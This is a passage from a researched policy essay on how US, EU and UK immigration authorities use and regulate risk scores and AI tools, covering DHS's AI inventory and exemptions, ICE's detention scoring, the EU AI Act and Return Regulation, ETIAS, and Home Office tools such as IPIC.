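Another part of the directive looks much stricter. It bars staff from using AI to "make or support decisions" based on the "unlawful or improper consideration" of characteristics that include race, religion, disability and "future behavior predictions". A flight-risk score is a prediction of future behaviour, and an officer who takes it into account is using it to support a decision.

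But the ban covers only unlawful or improper consideration, and in ordinary bond cases the law requires officials to consider whether someone will flee. Nationality is on the same list, and DHS could hardly apply immigration law without considering it, so the list can't be a complete ban on everything in it. DHS evidently didn't read it as one, since it still listed the Hurricane Score as deployed a year later, before retiring it by July 2026.

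It is unclear whether the directive is still in force. OMB gave agencies until late December 2025 to bring their internal policies into line with its memo, so DHS may have revised or replaced it. Fast Company's *Here are Custom and Border Protection's rules for using AI* reports that CBP has a directive with a similar ban on relying solely on AI, but that its rules contain several workarounds.

### How DHS classified its own tools

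Nextgov counted 238 uses of AI in the January 2026 inventory. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) breaks down only the active uses, which total 205. The table compares these figures with the ones Hysen, then DHS's chief AI officer, gave in December 2024.

| | December 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Active uses | 158 | 205 |
| Classed as high-impact (in 2024, "safety- and/or rights-impacting") | 39 | 51 |
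| Presumed high-impact, but exempted by DHS | 27 | 46 |
| Exempted for every 10 classed as high-impact | about 7 | about 9 |

DHS exempted nearly as many tools as it classed as high-impact, and many of the exempted tools belonged to ICE and CBP. The comparison is rough because the two memos define their categories slightly differently.

Some exemptions are sensible because the presumed categories are very broad. Hysen gives the example of a program that tells work permit applicants whether their uploaded photo is clear enough to print. Applicants can ignore the warning, and it doesn't affect the decision, so requiring USCIS to apply the full set of safeguards to the program would protect hardly anyone.

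CBP's surveillance towers along the border use AI to tell people apart from animals and vehicles. Hysen exempted them because agents review every alert before deciding what to do. He wrote that he would change his mind if the system predicted whether someone belonged to a smuggling group, or sent agents out without human review. He still told CBP to apply the safeguards because of public interest in the towers.

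*The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) uses border surveillance towers as an example of human review becoming a loophole. Agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go. An agent who reviews an alert can spot a false alarm, but never sees the people the system failed to flag. Froude also argues that people can't disregard an output once they have read it, so whatever they do next is based partly on the AI.

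Her point about the towers is persuasive, but the general argument is too broad. If any influence on a reader makes an output a principal basis for a decision, then every tool an officer looks at is high-impact, and the word "principal" adds nothing. The test should be how often the decision would have been different without the output. DHS could measure this for many tools with a trial like Dane County's.

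### The reasoning for ELITE

ELITE, the Palantir tool that extracts addresses from rap sheets and warrants, is one of the 46 exempted uses. DHS says it is exempt because it outputs only address data, officers check that data before acting, and they base enforcement on a full investigation that includes looking at the source of the output.

The first reason is the strongest. An address doesn't make anyone deportable, and an officer with the warrant open can check whether ELITE copied it correctly. If officers do this each time, the tool is close to a search function.

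The second reason isn't enough by itself, because OMB has said that a tool can be high-impact even with human oversight. It is also hard to reconcile with DHS's earlier practice. In 2024, Hysen classed the Hurricane Score as rights-impacting because it was one of many factors that informed officers' decisions. By that standard, a tool that supplies enforcement leads would seem to qualify too.

Suppose ICE is looking for two men with removal orders, and ELITE finds an address for only one of them. Officers confirm the address and arrest him. The removal order is the legal basis for the arrest, but the software helped determine which of the two men ICE arrested. It is debatable whether that makes its output "a principal basis". The output is more clearly a principal basis if the address is out of date and a different family now lives there, since it may be the only reason officers went there.

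The memo also limits what DHS has to assess, because its safeguards apply only to the AI inside a system. Froude describes ELITE as an app that ICE agents use to map potential deportation targets in an area. In its entry, DHS assesses the part that reads addresses. If the map only displays records by rules that people wrote, it may not count as AI, even though it could determine which neighbourhood officers go to.

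Like DHS, the Department of Energy has reclassified AI tools. FedScoop reports that in April 2026 it moved both of its deployed high-impact uses out of that category, though those were general office assistants.

### The missed deadline

When DHS published the inventory in January, several tools that it did accept as high-impact did not yet meet the requirements due in April. Mobile Fortify, an app that ICE and CBP use to identify people by their faces or fingerprints, had been in use since May 2025. ICE had not finished its impact assessment or monitoring plan for the app, and had not set up a fail-safe or an appeal process.

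DHS published its update in July, more than three months after the deadline. By then, according to FedScoop, it had filled in most of the missing safeguards. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, asked whether the tools met the requirements between April and July, when DHS was supposed to switch off any that didn't. DHS did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment.

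Some of the changes in July reduced what the public could see:

- CBP reclassified a mobile identity tool for travellers as not high-impact. It gave no reason and deleted the safeguards it had previously described. Unless CBP published its reasons somewhere else, this appears to break OMB's rule that agencies must publish a justification.

- ICE moved a licence-plate reader back to "pilot", although the tool had been operational since September 2025. It also removed the safeguard fields, all of which had read "in progress". ICE may really have scaled the tool back, but it didn't say so, and the new label exempts the tool from the duty to stop.

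- ICE listed a translation tool as deployed since June 2025. The January inventory had described it as not yet in use. The student from the first section could have had an interview through this tool months before the public could learn that ICE was using it.

The translation entry also shows that the inventory can inform the public, although late. It lists the vendor, the risks and the steps ICE took to reduce them. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, called it a good disclosure.

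### What the watchdogs found

In an early 2025 review of DHS's handling of AI, the department's Inspector General praised it for appointing a chief AI officer and setting up working groups but identified 20 areas for improvement, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025). Nextgov later noted that DHS had at first left 66 uses of AI, including ICE's face recognition system, out of its mandatory reporting. The review process for face recognition was also inadequate, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*.

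The Inspector General advised DHS's Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties to finish its framework for AI risks and ensure it had enough resources to oversee AI, according to Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. Shah, whose organisation campaigns against DHS's use of these tools, wrote in April 2025 that the new administration had gutted that office. If so, DHS has lost one of the few internal reviewers whose main job was to protect people's rights.

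In February 2026 the DHS Inspector General listed eight open reviews. One covers how DHS manages biometrics and personal data, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS Inspector General launches investigations into ICE, CBP* (2026). None is about custody scores or how DHS decides which tools are high-impact.

GAO reached a more favourable conclusion that month, finding that the January inventory contained the required information. But EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the entries give little detail about how well the immigration enforcement tools perform. An agency can therefore provide all the required information without giving readers enough to judge whether a tool works. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford concluded in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency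 Law* (2026) that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

### Why the detention score falls outside the rules

All of these safeguards apply only to AI tools. Hysen of DHS wrote in December 2024 that the RCA "is not AI and it is not listed in our inventory". The Biden-era memo excluded "systems whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", and he concluded that the RCA only automates rules that ICE officers used to apply on paper forms. OMB kept the exclusion in 2025. FedScoop's reports on the January and July 2026 inventories mention no entry for the RCA.

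DHS's position that the RCA is not AI is more convincing than Shah's description of it as "seemingly" AI-powered, because people appear to have chosen the RCA's points without fitting them to data.

The RCA and the Hurricane Score differ in where their weights came from, not in complexity, since OMB also says that no system is too simple to count as AI. Suppose two scores each add 2 points for having no stable address. An official picked the number for one, and a computer estimated it from past cases for the other. Strangely, only the second is AI under the memo, although it is the one with some evidence behind it. An agency can therefore avoid the duty to test a score by not basing it on data.

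OMB has a reason to limit what the memo covers, because otherwise it would apply to every payroll program and spreadsheet in the government. People can also read and check human-written rules, at least in principle. This second argument is weak for the RCA, because ICE kept the RCA's rules secret for years.

If the memo did cover the RCA, DHS would struggle to claim an exemption. The presumed categories mention detention by name, and officers almost never rejected the program's recommendations to detain. ICE would have to test the score against real outcomes and consider offering an appeal. Hysen noted that the RCA remains subject to DHS's general rules on information technology, privacy and civil rights. Those rules were presumably in place when ICE made its protection-order error. Directive 139-08 wouldn't help either, because its bans also apply only to AI.

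GAO also found in 2024 that DHS did not verify whether the entries in its AI inventory were really AI. One of the two cybersecurity entries GAO examined was not AI.

This also makes it harder to tell what DHS has stopped using. Shah reports that by the end of 2024 DHS had shut down both Asylum Text Analytics, which looked for copied asylum stories, and the model that predicted whether to approve requests to extend a stay. But some other tools that DHS marked as "retired" had left the inventory only because DHS decided they weren't AI.

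### A bill in Congress

The next administration could withdraw the memo. A statute would be harder to undo, but a recent Senate bill on immigration enforcement, the *Oversight, Protection, and Enforcement Notification Act* (S. 4589, 2026), does not deal with AI or risk scores. Senator Michael Bennet introduced it on 20 May 2026, and it went to the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

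The bill would still change who makes the first custody decision. ICE and CBP could not arrest or detain anyone without a warrant from a federal magistrate judge or a Senate-confirmed federal judge. A judge outside the executive branch would therefore look at each case at the start, including cases where detention is now mandatory. The bill doesn't specify what the judge should consider, and it doesn't create a right to a bond hearing afterwards.

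The bill would stop officers from using ICE's own administrative warrants to enter a home, except when someone "is determined to be a flight risk or a danger to the public". It doesn't specify who makes that determination or on what evidence, so an agency could try to rely on a risk score. To prevent that, Congress would have to define how the determination is made, for example by requiring a judge to base it on evidence about the individual.

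The bill would also require DHS to re-establish its civil rights office, with direct access to the Secretary, and to publish figures on people it detained or arrested by mistake. Those figures would presumably leave out people whom ICE detained lawfully but who would have come to court anyway, since nobody can identify them.

### Who can enforce the rules in court?

The student could not sue ICE for skipping one of OMB's safeguards. According to a footnote in the memo, it governs only agencies' own use of AI and does not create rights for the public. OMB is the main enforcer. In November 2024, more than 100 organisations, including the privacy group EPIC (2024), asked OMB to make DHS shut down tools that broke the Biden-era rules and to refuse any extensions. OMB approved extensions for five of the tools, including two that search social media.

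People in detention have to rely on older law in a bond hearing or a habeas petition. The New York class action, for example, rested on ICE's duty to consider each person individually, which applied whether or not the RCA was AI. An agency's failure to test a score might still help such a case as evidence that the agency had no good reason to trust the score.

The Senate bill would create a more direct remedy for arrests made without the required warrant. The government could not use information from such an arrest to prove that the person was deportable, and the person could ask the judge to end the removal case. An agency might take this remedy more seriously than a blank field in an inventory. But it would apply only when the warrant was missing, so a badly designed risk score would not trigger it.

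Anyone can also sue for records under the Freedom of Information Act. In *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*, the group sought every question in the RCA, the weight of each answer and every possible outcome. Just Futures Law's *Pangea Legal Services et al v USCIS et al (DHS AI FOIA)* describes a wider suit that campaigners and legal aid lawyers brought in October 2024 over AI at DHS, USCIS and ICE. These suits can expose a bad formula whether or not the government calls it AI. But they are slow, and ICE changed the RCA again five months after the government settled the academics' suit over its scoring rules.

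## What do European Union rules require?

The European Union's AI Act, a statute adopted in 2024, classes most tools that assess individual migrants as high-risk. Agencies may use these tools but must meet certain duties. Unlike withdrawing OMB's memo, changing the Act requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. They have already agreed to an amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, that postponed the duties for high-risk migration tools to 2 December 2027.

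The Return Regulation, another new law, sets the rules for detaining people whom EU countries order to leave. It defines the risk of absconding with a list of criteria that looks rather like a scoring sheet. The AI Act doesn't set rules on whom a country may detain.

### Which migration tools are high-risk?

Annex III of the AI Act lists the high-risk uses. Its entry on migration, asylum and border control has four parts:

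- polygraphs and similar tools, such as software that rates a visa applicant's truthfulness from her voice

- tools that assess the risk a person poses, including risks to security or health and the risk of irregular migration

- tools that help officials examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, or judge the evidence for them

- tools that detect, recognise or identify people, apart from checks of travel documents

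Article 6(3) exempts some tools that would otherwise be on the list, including those that only do a preparatory task. The AI Act Service Desk's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, a European Commission guide, gives examples. Software that highlights word-for-word differences between an asylum seeker's two statements is exempt, but it is high-risk if it labels one of the differences a credibility concern. Similarly, a tool that extracts all the location data from a man's phone may count as preparatory, but one that checks whether the data support his account of his journey does not.

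The exemption never covers profiling, which means automatically evaluating a person from data about them. The Service Desk therefore denies the exemption to any tool that scores, flags or ranks a named person for officials to act on, even if a human makes the final assessment. DHS exempted many of its tools partly because officers check the output, but an EU agency could not use that argument for a risk score.

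The AI Act doesn't govern DHS, but applying the Service Desk's examples to the American tools shows where the two systems differ.

| American tool | Probable status under the AI Act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Score | High-risk | It rates a named person, and officers use the rating to decide how strictly to treat them |
| RCA | Not covered | People seem to have chosen its points by hand, so it is probably not AI |
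| Asylum Text Analytics | High-risk | It gives officials a signal about whether a story is credible |
| ICE's translation tool | Exempt | Translating an interview for the file is preparatory |
| CBP's surveillance towers | High-risk | Their alerts about people prompt agents to respond |

*Regulating AI at Europe's Borders* (2024), a legal commentary on Verfassungsblog, argues that this classification is flawed and that the Act's exceptions would make it harder to hold agencies to account.

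### Would a detention score be covered?

None of the Service Desk's examples is a score that predicts absconding, but such a score would fit its description of a high-risk tool quite well, since it evaluates a named person who has entered the country and can lead to stricter treatment. The Service Desk also explains that migration tools need care because they affect vulnerable people who depend on what the authorities decide, which is truer of detainees than of almost anyone else. There is a seemingly weaker reading, on which a government could argue that the list covers entry and stay, whereas absconding concerns removal, and that someone already in the country illegally no longer poses a risk of irregular migration.

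A score whose points officials chose by hand is harder to bring under the Act, because the Service Desk does not regard a plain rules engine as AI. OMB's memo has the same gap, but the European guidance closes part of it. In one of its examples, an AI system calculates how often people on different routes overstay, and a separate program applies those rates to named travellers. The AI system produces only statistics and the separate program isn't AI, but the two are high-risk when used together to flag individuals.

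If an EU ministry used machine learning to set the points for a detention score, the whole scoring system might therefore be covered, but it probably wouldn't be if an official made the points up. As in the United States, fewer rules would apply to the score with less evidence behind it. Article 22 of the GDPR avoids this problem because it covers any kind of automated processing, though it applies only to decisions based solely on that processing.

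### The ban on predicting crime

Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act bans using AI to predict crime from profiling alone. Statewatch's *Annex I* lists tools that also use other grounds for the prediction as high-risk rather than banned.

In detention cases, this ban matters more for assessments of danger than of flight risk. The Return Regulation lets countries detain people as security risks, for example when there are reasonable indications that someone intends to commit a serious offence. A model that inferred such an intention from a person's age, nationality and neighbourhood would fit the ban's description.

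But going into hiding or overstaying a visa is not necessarily a crime, so a tool that predicts either may fall outside the ban. In one example from the Service Desk, software looks at a traveller's recent online searches, infers that she is likely to migrate irregularly, and flags her to border guards. The Act permits this as a high-risk use unless it is social scoring (rating someone's general trustworthiness across different parts of life) or a banned prediction of crime.

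The Return Regulation may blur the distinction between predicting flight and predicting crime. It forbids people under a return order to abscond, and it lets countries impose prison sentences for failing to cooperate if national law provides for them. Where absconding is an offence, a lawyer could argue that a flight-risk score based only on profiling is a banned prediction of crime. An agency might defeat that argument by adding evidence of the person's conduct, such as a missed appointment.

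The two predictions arguably warrant different treatment, even though being detained on the basis of either affects a person in much the same way. Police normally arrest people for something they are suspected of having done, so they can manage without forecasts. Detention for flight risk always depends on a forecast, and if the software were banned, officers would make that forecast themselves.

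### Oversight, registers and explanations

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and sets out what the overseer must be able to do. These powers help only if overseers use them, and ICE's supervisors rarely used similar powers when the RCA recommended detention.

The Act also requires two people to check biometric matches. Suppose each officer notices 70% of wrong matches. One officer would let 30 wrong matches in 100 through, while two working independently would let through only 9. However, the Act allows an exemption from this check in migration and border control. A border agency that uses it could act on a match that only one officer has confirmed, even though an error could get the wrong traveller stopped or held.

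Agencies will have to register their high-risk migration tools, but in a part of the register that the public cannot see. The American rules are more open on this point. DHS's inventory has left out some tools and reported others late, but outsiders learned from it what went into the Hurricane Score and that nobody could appeal it.

The secrecy also weakens the right to an explanation under Article 86. Someone who doesn't know that an agency used a scoring tool has little reason to ask for an explanation of it. The right would be much more useful if agencies had to mention the tool in their decisions.

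### What applies before December 2027

The high-risk duties had been due to start in August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, delayed them, added two bans and gave the EU's AI Office new enforcement powers, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. The delay had some justification, because in May 2026 the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) were still out for consultation, so agencies had no final guidance on which tools counted as high-risk.

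| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| Now | The AI Act's bans, the GDPR, and the detention rules in the 2008 Return Directive |
| October 2027 | The Return Regulation's rules on absconding and detention |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's duties for high-risk migration tools |
| Later | The same duties for large EU databases |

Until December 2027, the main protection against a detention score is Article 22 of the GDPR, together with the *SCHUFA* ruling that a score can itself count as the decision. These rules protect people most when officers nearly always follow the score, and less when officers only take it into account. The AI Act's duties would help most in the second case.

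The AI Act's preamble also states, in Recital 60, that governments must never use AI to get around the Refugee Convention or to send people back to persecution. Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the Act's articles.

### ETIAS: screening travellers before they leave home

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) is a planned €20 travel permit for visitors such as British and American tourists. It shows how the EU intends to combine automated screening with human review, in five steps:

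1. The traveller applies online.

2. Software compares the application with a set of screening rules.

3. A match, called a hit, sends the application to officials in a national unit.

4. The officials process it by hand, and approve or refuse it.

5. A traveller whom they refuse can appeal.

Suppose one rule reflects a high overstay rate among people in their twenties from a certain region. A 24-year-old nurse from that region applies to attend her sister's wedding in Lyon, and the software produces a hit. Nobody has yet found anything worrying about her in particular. An official who asks for the wedding invitation and her employment contract is reviewing her case, but if he refuses her because of the hit, the rule has in effect made the decision. To appeal effectively, she would need to know roughly what the rule was.

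A broader screening rule produces more hits and leaves officials less time to review each traveller, so whoever writes the rules also affects the quality of the review.

The Service Desk classes AI that produces such flags during travel authorisation as high-risk, while software that only checks whether an application is complete is exempt. One clear merit of the design is that officials spend their time on the people the system might turn away. Delay also does less harm here than in detention, since the nurse waits at home.

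It is unclear when any of this will start. The EU postponed the launch of ETIAS again in August 2026, according to Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026). Corry (2026) traced the delay to the Entry/Exit System, which records travellers' border crossings, in *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*. More than 150 fraudulent application sites were already online, though the official one had not opened. Rowland (2026) reported in *ETIAS* that there was still no launch date by mid-October and that a launch in 2026 looked unlikely. If ETIAS starts before December 2027, it will start before the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to anyone.

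### Whom may EU countries detain?

The Return Regulation replaces the 2008 Return Directive. Parliament adopted it in June 2026 by 418 votes to 218, according to *The Regulation of Shame*, a critical analysis by Majcher (2026). It came into force on 16 October as Regulation (EU) 2026/2280, but Castellaneta (2026) notes in *The Return Regulation comes into force today* that some provisions, including the rules on absconding and detention, apply only a year later.

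Supporters of the regulation want more people to leave when they are told to. Ireland's justice minister said that around two in three do not, according to The Brussels Times' *EU fast-tracks return rules amid sharp rise in migration expulsions* (2026). Not all of them have absconded. Some stay because their own country will not issue travel documents, a problem noted in the regulation. A model trained on who failed to leave would wrongly treat a man waiting at a known address for a passport as having absconded.

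The text that Parliament adopted appears in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). In four situations, it presumes a risk of absconding "unless proven otherwise":

- The person entered a member state, or moved to one, without authorisation, or tried to.

- Another member state has already ordered them to leave.

- They broke a condition such as reporting to the authorities or living at a set address, or showed that they intended to.

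- They came back despite a valid entry ban.

For everyone else, officials must make an overall assessment that includes at least one further criterion. The criteria include having no reliable address, staying past the departure deadline, using false documents, missing required return counselling, and having neither social ties nor enough money to live on. Countries can add other criteria.

The new rules list six grounds for detention, including a risk of absconding, hampering removal, posing a security risk and failing to cooperate, and countries can add more. The 2008 directive refers in particular to two, the risk of absconding and attempts to avoid or hamper removal, according to EU Law Analysis (2026). The new rules still require an individual assessment, and detention must be proportionate.

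The normal limit on detention is 12 months. It rises to 24 if, for example, the person does not cooperate or another country is slow to send documents. It can be extended by up to six more months if removal becomes more likely and there is still a risk of absconding. The total of 30 months compares with 18 under the old directive, according to *European Parliament approval of the Return Regulation* by ECRE, a network of refugee organisations. ECRE adds that a country need not count time spent in detention in another member state, so detention could in effect become indefinite. Courts can extend detention beyond the normal maximum for people classed as security risks, with a review at least every three months.

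For most detainees, the regulation requires a review at least every six months. If an administrative authority ordered the detention, a judge must also be able to rule on whether it is lawful, but each country sets its own deadline for that ruling. Someone detained because of a wrong address could therefore wait longer for a judge in one country than in another.

### Could the criteria work as a score?

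The presumption already works like a crude score in which any one of four facts puts someone over the cut-off. ICE's 2015 formula was similar, since a recent unauthorised entry was usually enough for a high flight risk rating.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 1,000 people entered a country without authorisation and 300 of them would abscond. The presumption applies to all 1,000, including the 700 who would stay in touch with the authorities. A tool that was right about 70% of each group would wrongly flag 210 of those 700 and miss 90 of the 300 absconders. Even a mediocre score would distinguish between these people better than the presumption does. A detainee with a low score might want to use it to prove that he is not a flight risk, and allowing this would be close to the release-only rule.

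Without something of that kind, the presumption is hard to rebut. A man who crossed the border illegally eight years ago can show that he has since lived at one address and kept every appointment, but he cannot prove what he will do next month. The regulation doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

The criteria for the overall assessment would be easier to turn into points. If the student from the first section had overstayed her visa in an EU country rather than the United States, the presumption would not apply, because she entered lawfully, unless she had, for example, broken a reporting condition or moved to another member state without permission. A ministry's program might give her 2 points because her only recorded address is a dormitory she has left, and 2 more because her file shows no family and no income. If the cut-off were 3, the program would report a risk of absconding.

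The regulation requires officials to go further and look at her circumstances as a whole. They must also give her a written decision with reasons in fact and in law. "No reliable address" is a fact about her, unlike "four points," and her lawyer could answer it with a letter from her aunt. In this respect she would be better off than the people ICE scored with the RCA, who never saw the result.

Return decisions must take effect within 30 days, and Castellaneta doubts that officials with a heavy workload can meet such deadlines and still assess each case carefully. A program that fills in the criteria from a database would save them time but repeat any errors in the data. In EDRi's *What you need to know about the EU's new digital deportation regime* (2026), campaigners predict that enforcement will rely heavily on technology and data collection.

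Some of the criteria would also penalise people for being poor. The IDC, a coalition that campaigns against immigration detention, made this objection to the member states' earlier draft, and the adopted text still mentions insufficient means of subsistence. Poverty may predict missed appointments, since people without money move more often and struggle to pay for transport. But covering their fares would reduce some of that risk far more cheaply than detaining them.

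Countries that wanted a true score would have an opening in the rules on alternatives to detention, such as a financial guarantee or electronic monitoring. Officials considering these alternatives must take into account the "level" of the absconding risk. They can use a list of criteria to decide whether there is a risk but not how large it is, so a program that grades people from 1 to 5 would be an obvious way to estimate its size.

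The power to add criteria is the other opening for risk scoring. PICUM's *JHA Council endorses police raids of private homes to search for migrants* warned about this flexibility when it was still part of the member states' draft. A government could try to write "a high score in the ministry's risk assessment" into national law as a criterion. It might then argue that the same law authorises automated scoring under Article 22 of the GDPR. It would still have to let people challenge the result before a human reviewer. If officials had chosen the points by hand, the AI Act probably would not apply to the score, even after December 2027.

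## What have Britain and Canada done?

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the European Union, but in February 2026 it replaced the general ban on fully automated decisions with rules that mostly allow them. In Canada, under a government-wide directive, a questionnaire determines when a human must make the final decision. As far as is known, neither country uses a trained model to choose whom to detain, but Britain has software that recommends enforcement action against migrants, and Canada has a points form used to help decide where detainees are held.

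### Britain's visa streaming tool

The Home Office, the ministry that runs British immigration, began rating visa applications red, amber or green in 2015, according to Ross Kelly of the technology news site DIGIT. Its "streaming tool" based the ratings partly on the applicant's nationality. Officials made the final decision but looked harder at applications with a worse rating.

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI) and Foxglove, a legal campaign group, challenged the tool in court. They argued that it was irrational and broke the Equality Act 2010, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020).

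The campaigners also said that the tool created a feedback loop. Suppose officials spend 5 minutes on a green application and 40 on a red one (the numbers are made up). They will find more reasons to refuse the red ones, even if both groups are equally honest. If those refusals then count against the nationality, next year's applicants from the same country will be judged against a worse record.

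JCWI's barristers also said in Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020) that the Home Office encouraged officials to use the rating when deciding the application itself, and that this promoted confirmation bias. For example, an official who expects problems in a red-rated application may treat an ordinary gap in a bank statement as suspicious.

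The Home Office conceded before a hearing. In a letter of 3 August 2020, it promised to stop using the visa algorithm and finish a redesign by 30 October, according to Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm* (2020). It also promised to assess any new system's effects on equality and data protection, and to disclose the results. HuffPost UK reported that from 7 August officials sorted nearly all applications by facts about the individual, such as previous travel, and left nationality out.

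Monckton Chambers called this the first known successful challenge to an algorithmic decision-making system. It succeeded in practice but set no precedent, because no judge ruled on the discrimination claim, which the Home Office rejected. The Home Office might have had a defence in court, since the Equality Act lets ministers authorise some differences in treatment by nationality in immigration.

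### A tool that recommends enforcement

The Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool (IPIC) is more closely related to detention, because it helps officials manage the cases of people the government wants to remove. The campaign group Privacy International obtained training manuals and impact assessments for the tool under freedom of information law, and the Guardian reported on them in November 2024.

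According to those documents, IPIC uses records that include ethnicity, health markers, biometric data and criminal convictions. It recommends which case an official should take up or what to do next. An official who rejects a recommendation has to write an explanation and tick boxes giving the reasons, while one who accepts it clicks a button and confirms that the other records are up to date.

If an official spends two minutes reading each of 100 recommendations and eight more on each rejection, rejecting 20 wrong ones adds 160 minutes to a 200-minute job. An official with a target to meet therefore has a good reason to let doubtful recommendations through, even without automation bias. In ICE's RCA, rejecting a recommendation also took longer than accepting it.

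The Home Office replied that IPIC isn't AI because it follows fixed rules and does not learn from data. It said that the tool saves time by putting work in order, and that a human remains responsible for every decision. Saving time this way is a legitimate aim, since someone has to decide which of thousands of files to open first. But IPIC does more than sort files if it recommends a step such as removal and the official accepts with a click.

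Outsiders can't easily check how much more, because the Home Office blacked out parts of the documents it released. The Information Commissioner's Office, then the data protection regulator, upheld the redactions, accepting that an exemption protecting the operation of immigration controls covered them.

Privacy International has also complained about a tool that officials use when they periodically review whether someone on immigration bail must keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. Much less is publicly known about this tool than about ICE's Hurricane Score.

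### What Open Rights Group found

In October 2026 the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group published a survey of such tools, based on interviews, existing research and Home Office documents. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) reports that the Home Office is using or testing AI to estimate asylum seekers' ages, search the phones of people who enter irregularly, and flag possible sham marriages with a red or green light. Officials have also tried live face recognition at the port of Holyhead to find people with deportation orders, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Report warns use of AI in immigration system*.

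Chiusi's main complaint is secrecy. Officials often cite national security when they refuse requests for information, and in at least one case the authorities pressed a researcher to withdraw published findings. Outsiders don't know whether Cerberus, a border program meant to identify threats in advance, uses fixed rules or machine learning. In Open Rights Group's *New report*, Pete Wishart, a Scottish National Party MP, criticizes the Home Office for not telling asylum applicants when it has used AI in their cases, so they can't challenge a mistake.

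Two of the tools use GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that is now well behind the best. One summarises asylum interviews and the other answers questions about country policy documents. Open Rights Group warned in a June 2026 briefing that both can leave out a fact that matters to the decision. If a summary omits a man's account of his arrest, a caseworker who reads only the summary can't tell that anything is missing. The Home Office finished introducing the policy tool in July 2025 and the summaries in April 2026. It later confirmed that it had not followed the principles in the government's own AI Playbook, and said the tools had begun as pilots.

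The age estimates can affect detention directly, because officials may place a child they mistake for an adult in adult detention. More than 60 civil society groups signed a letter against the plan, saying the technology is unreliable, particularly for women and people of colour. The Home Office replied that immigration officers still make the decision and also consider other factors, such as the person's behaviour, according to JURIST's *Rights group warns against UK facial age estimation plans for asylum process* (2026).

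The evidence of secrecy is strong because the refusals and redactions are on record. It is harder to know how often the tools are wrong, and Chiusi is right that the Home Office should have to show that the tools work before relying on them. Open Rights Group also campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, but the report recommends strict regulation of high-risk tools, a public register and a narrower definition of national security.

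### From a ban to safeguards

Britain's old ban on solely automated decisions was its version of Article 22 of the GDPR. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Organisations may now make most such decisions if they provide safeguards. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the change applies from 5 February 2026 and is not retroactive.

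The new law works in three steps:

1. Is the decision significant? It is if it has a legal effect or a similarly serious one. Detention clearly qualifies.

2. Is it solely automated? It is if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone answering this question must consider how far the decision rests on profiling.

3. If both answers are yes, the organisation must tell the person about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

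The old ban still partly applies to decisions that use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health. An organisation may fully automate these decisions only with explicit consent, or if a contract or the law provides for the decision and there is a substantial public interest. This could matter for IPIC, which reportedly uses such data. If officials merely click "accept" on a decision as serious as removal, the Home Office would need a legal basis for full automation. Neither the restriction nor the safeguards apply when officials really review the recommendation.

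The scheme therefore depends on what "meaningful" means. The Act does not define the word, but a separate rule for the intelligence services helps to interpret it. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if no human has an opportunity "to accept, reject or influence the decision". Under that rule, merely giving someone the chance to click a button would count as enough human involvement. Parliament chose a different phrase for everyone else, which suggests that the Home Office needs to show more than an opportunity to intervene.

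Article 22D lets ministers declare by regulation, if both Houses of Parliament approve, that certain kinds of case do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to require a full reading of the file before detention, or to weaken the requirement by declaring that a supervisor's signature is enough.

Separate rules cover law enforcement. They let an authority skip the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, as long as a human meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. This is a serious drawback for someone in custody, because the review would come after the arrest.

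### What the regulator asks for

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from March, is more specific than the Act. Under the draft, the reviewer should assess the decision before it takes effect, have the authority to change it, understand the system's limits and consider the relevant data. The reviewer must do this for every person, so spot checks are not enough because they leave the other decisions unreviewed.

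By this standard, whether an official who clicks "accept" was meaningfully involved depends on whether they read the file first, which the click doesn't show. Under the draft, organisations should also record how the human took part. IPIC produces such a record for rejections, but the reported process would leave little evidence that an official had thought before accepting.

The guidance may also not cover points scores, because it does not treat every automated output as a decision. A system may simply apply a rule that a human has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. The Home Office could try to describe IPIC that way. The better reading is that IPIC's scores are decisions even if an official wrote the formula, because the tool evaluates someone's health, convictions and immigration history. The draft's example of a decision is a lettings platform that assesses people's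 past behaviour.

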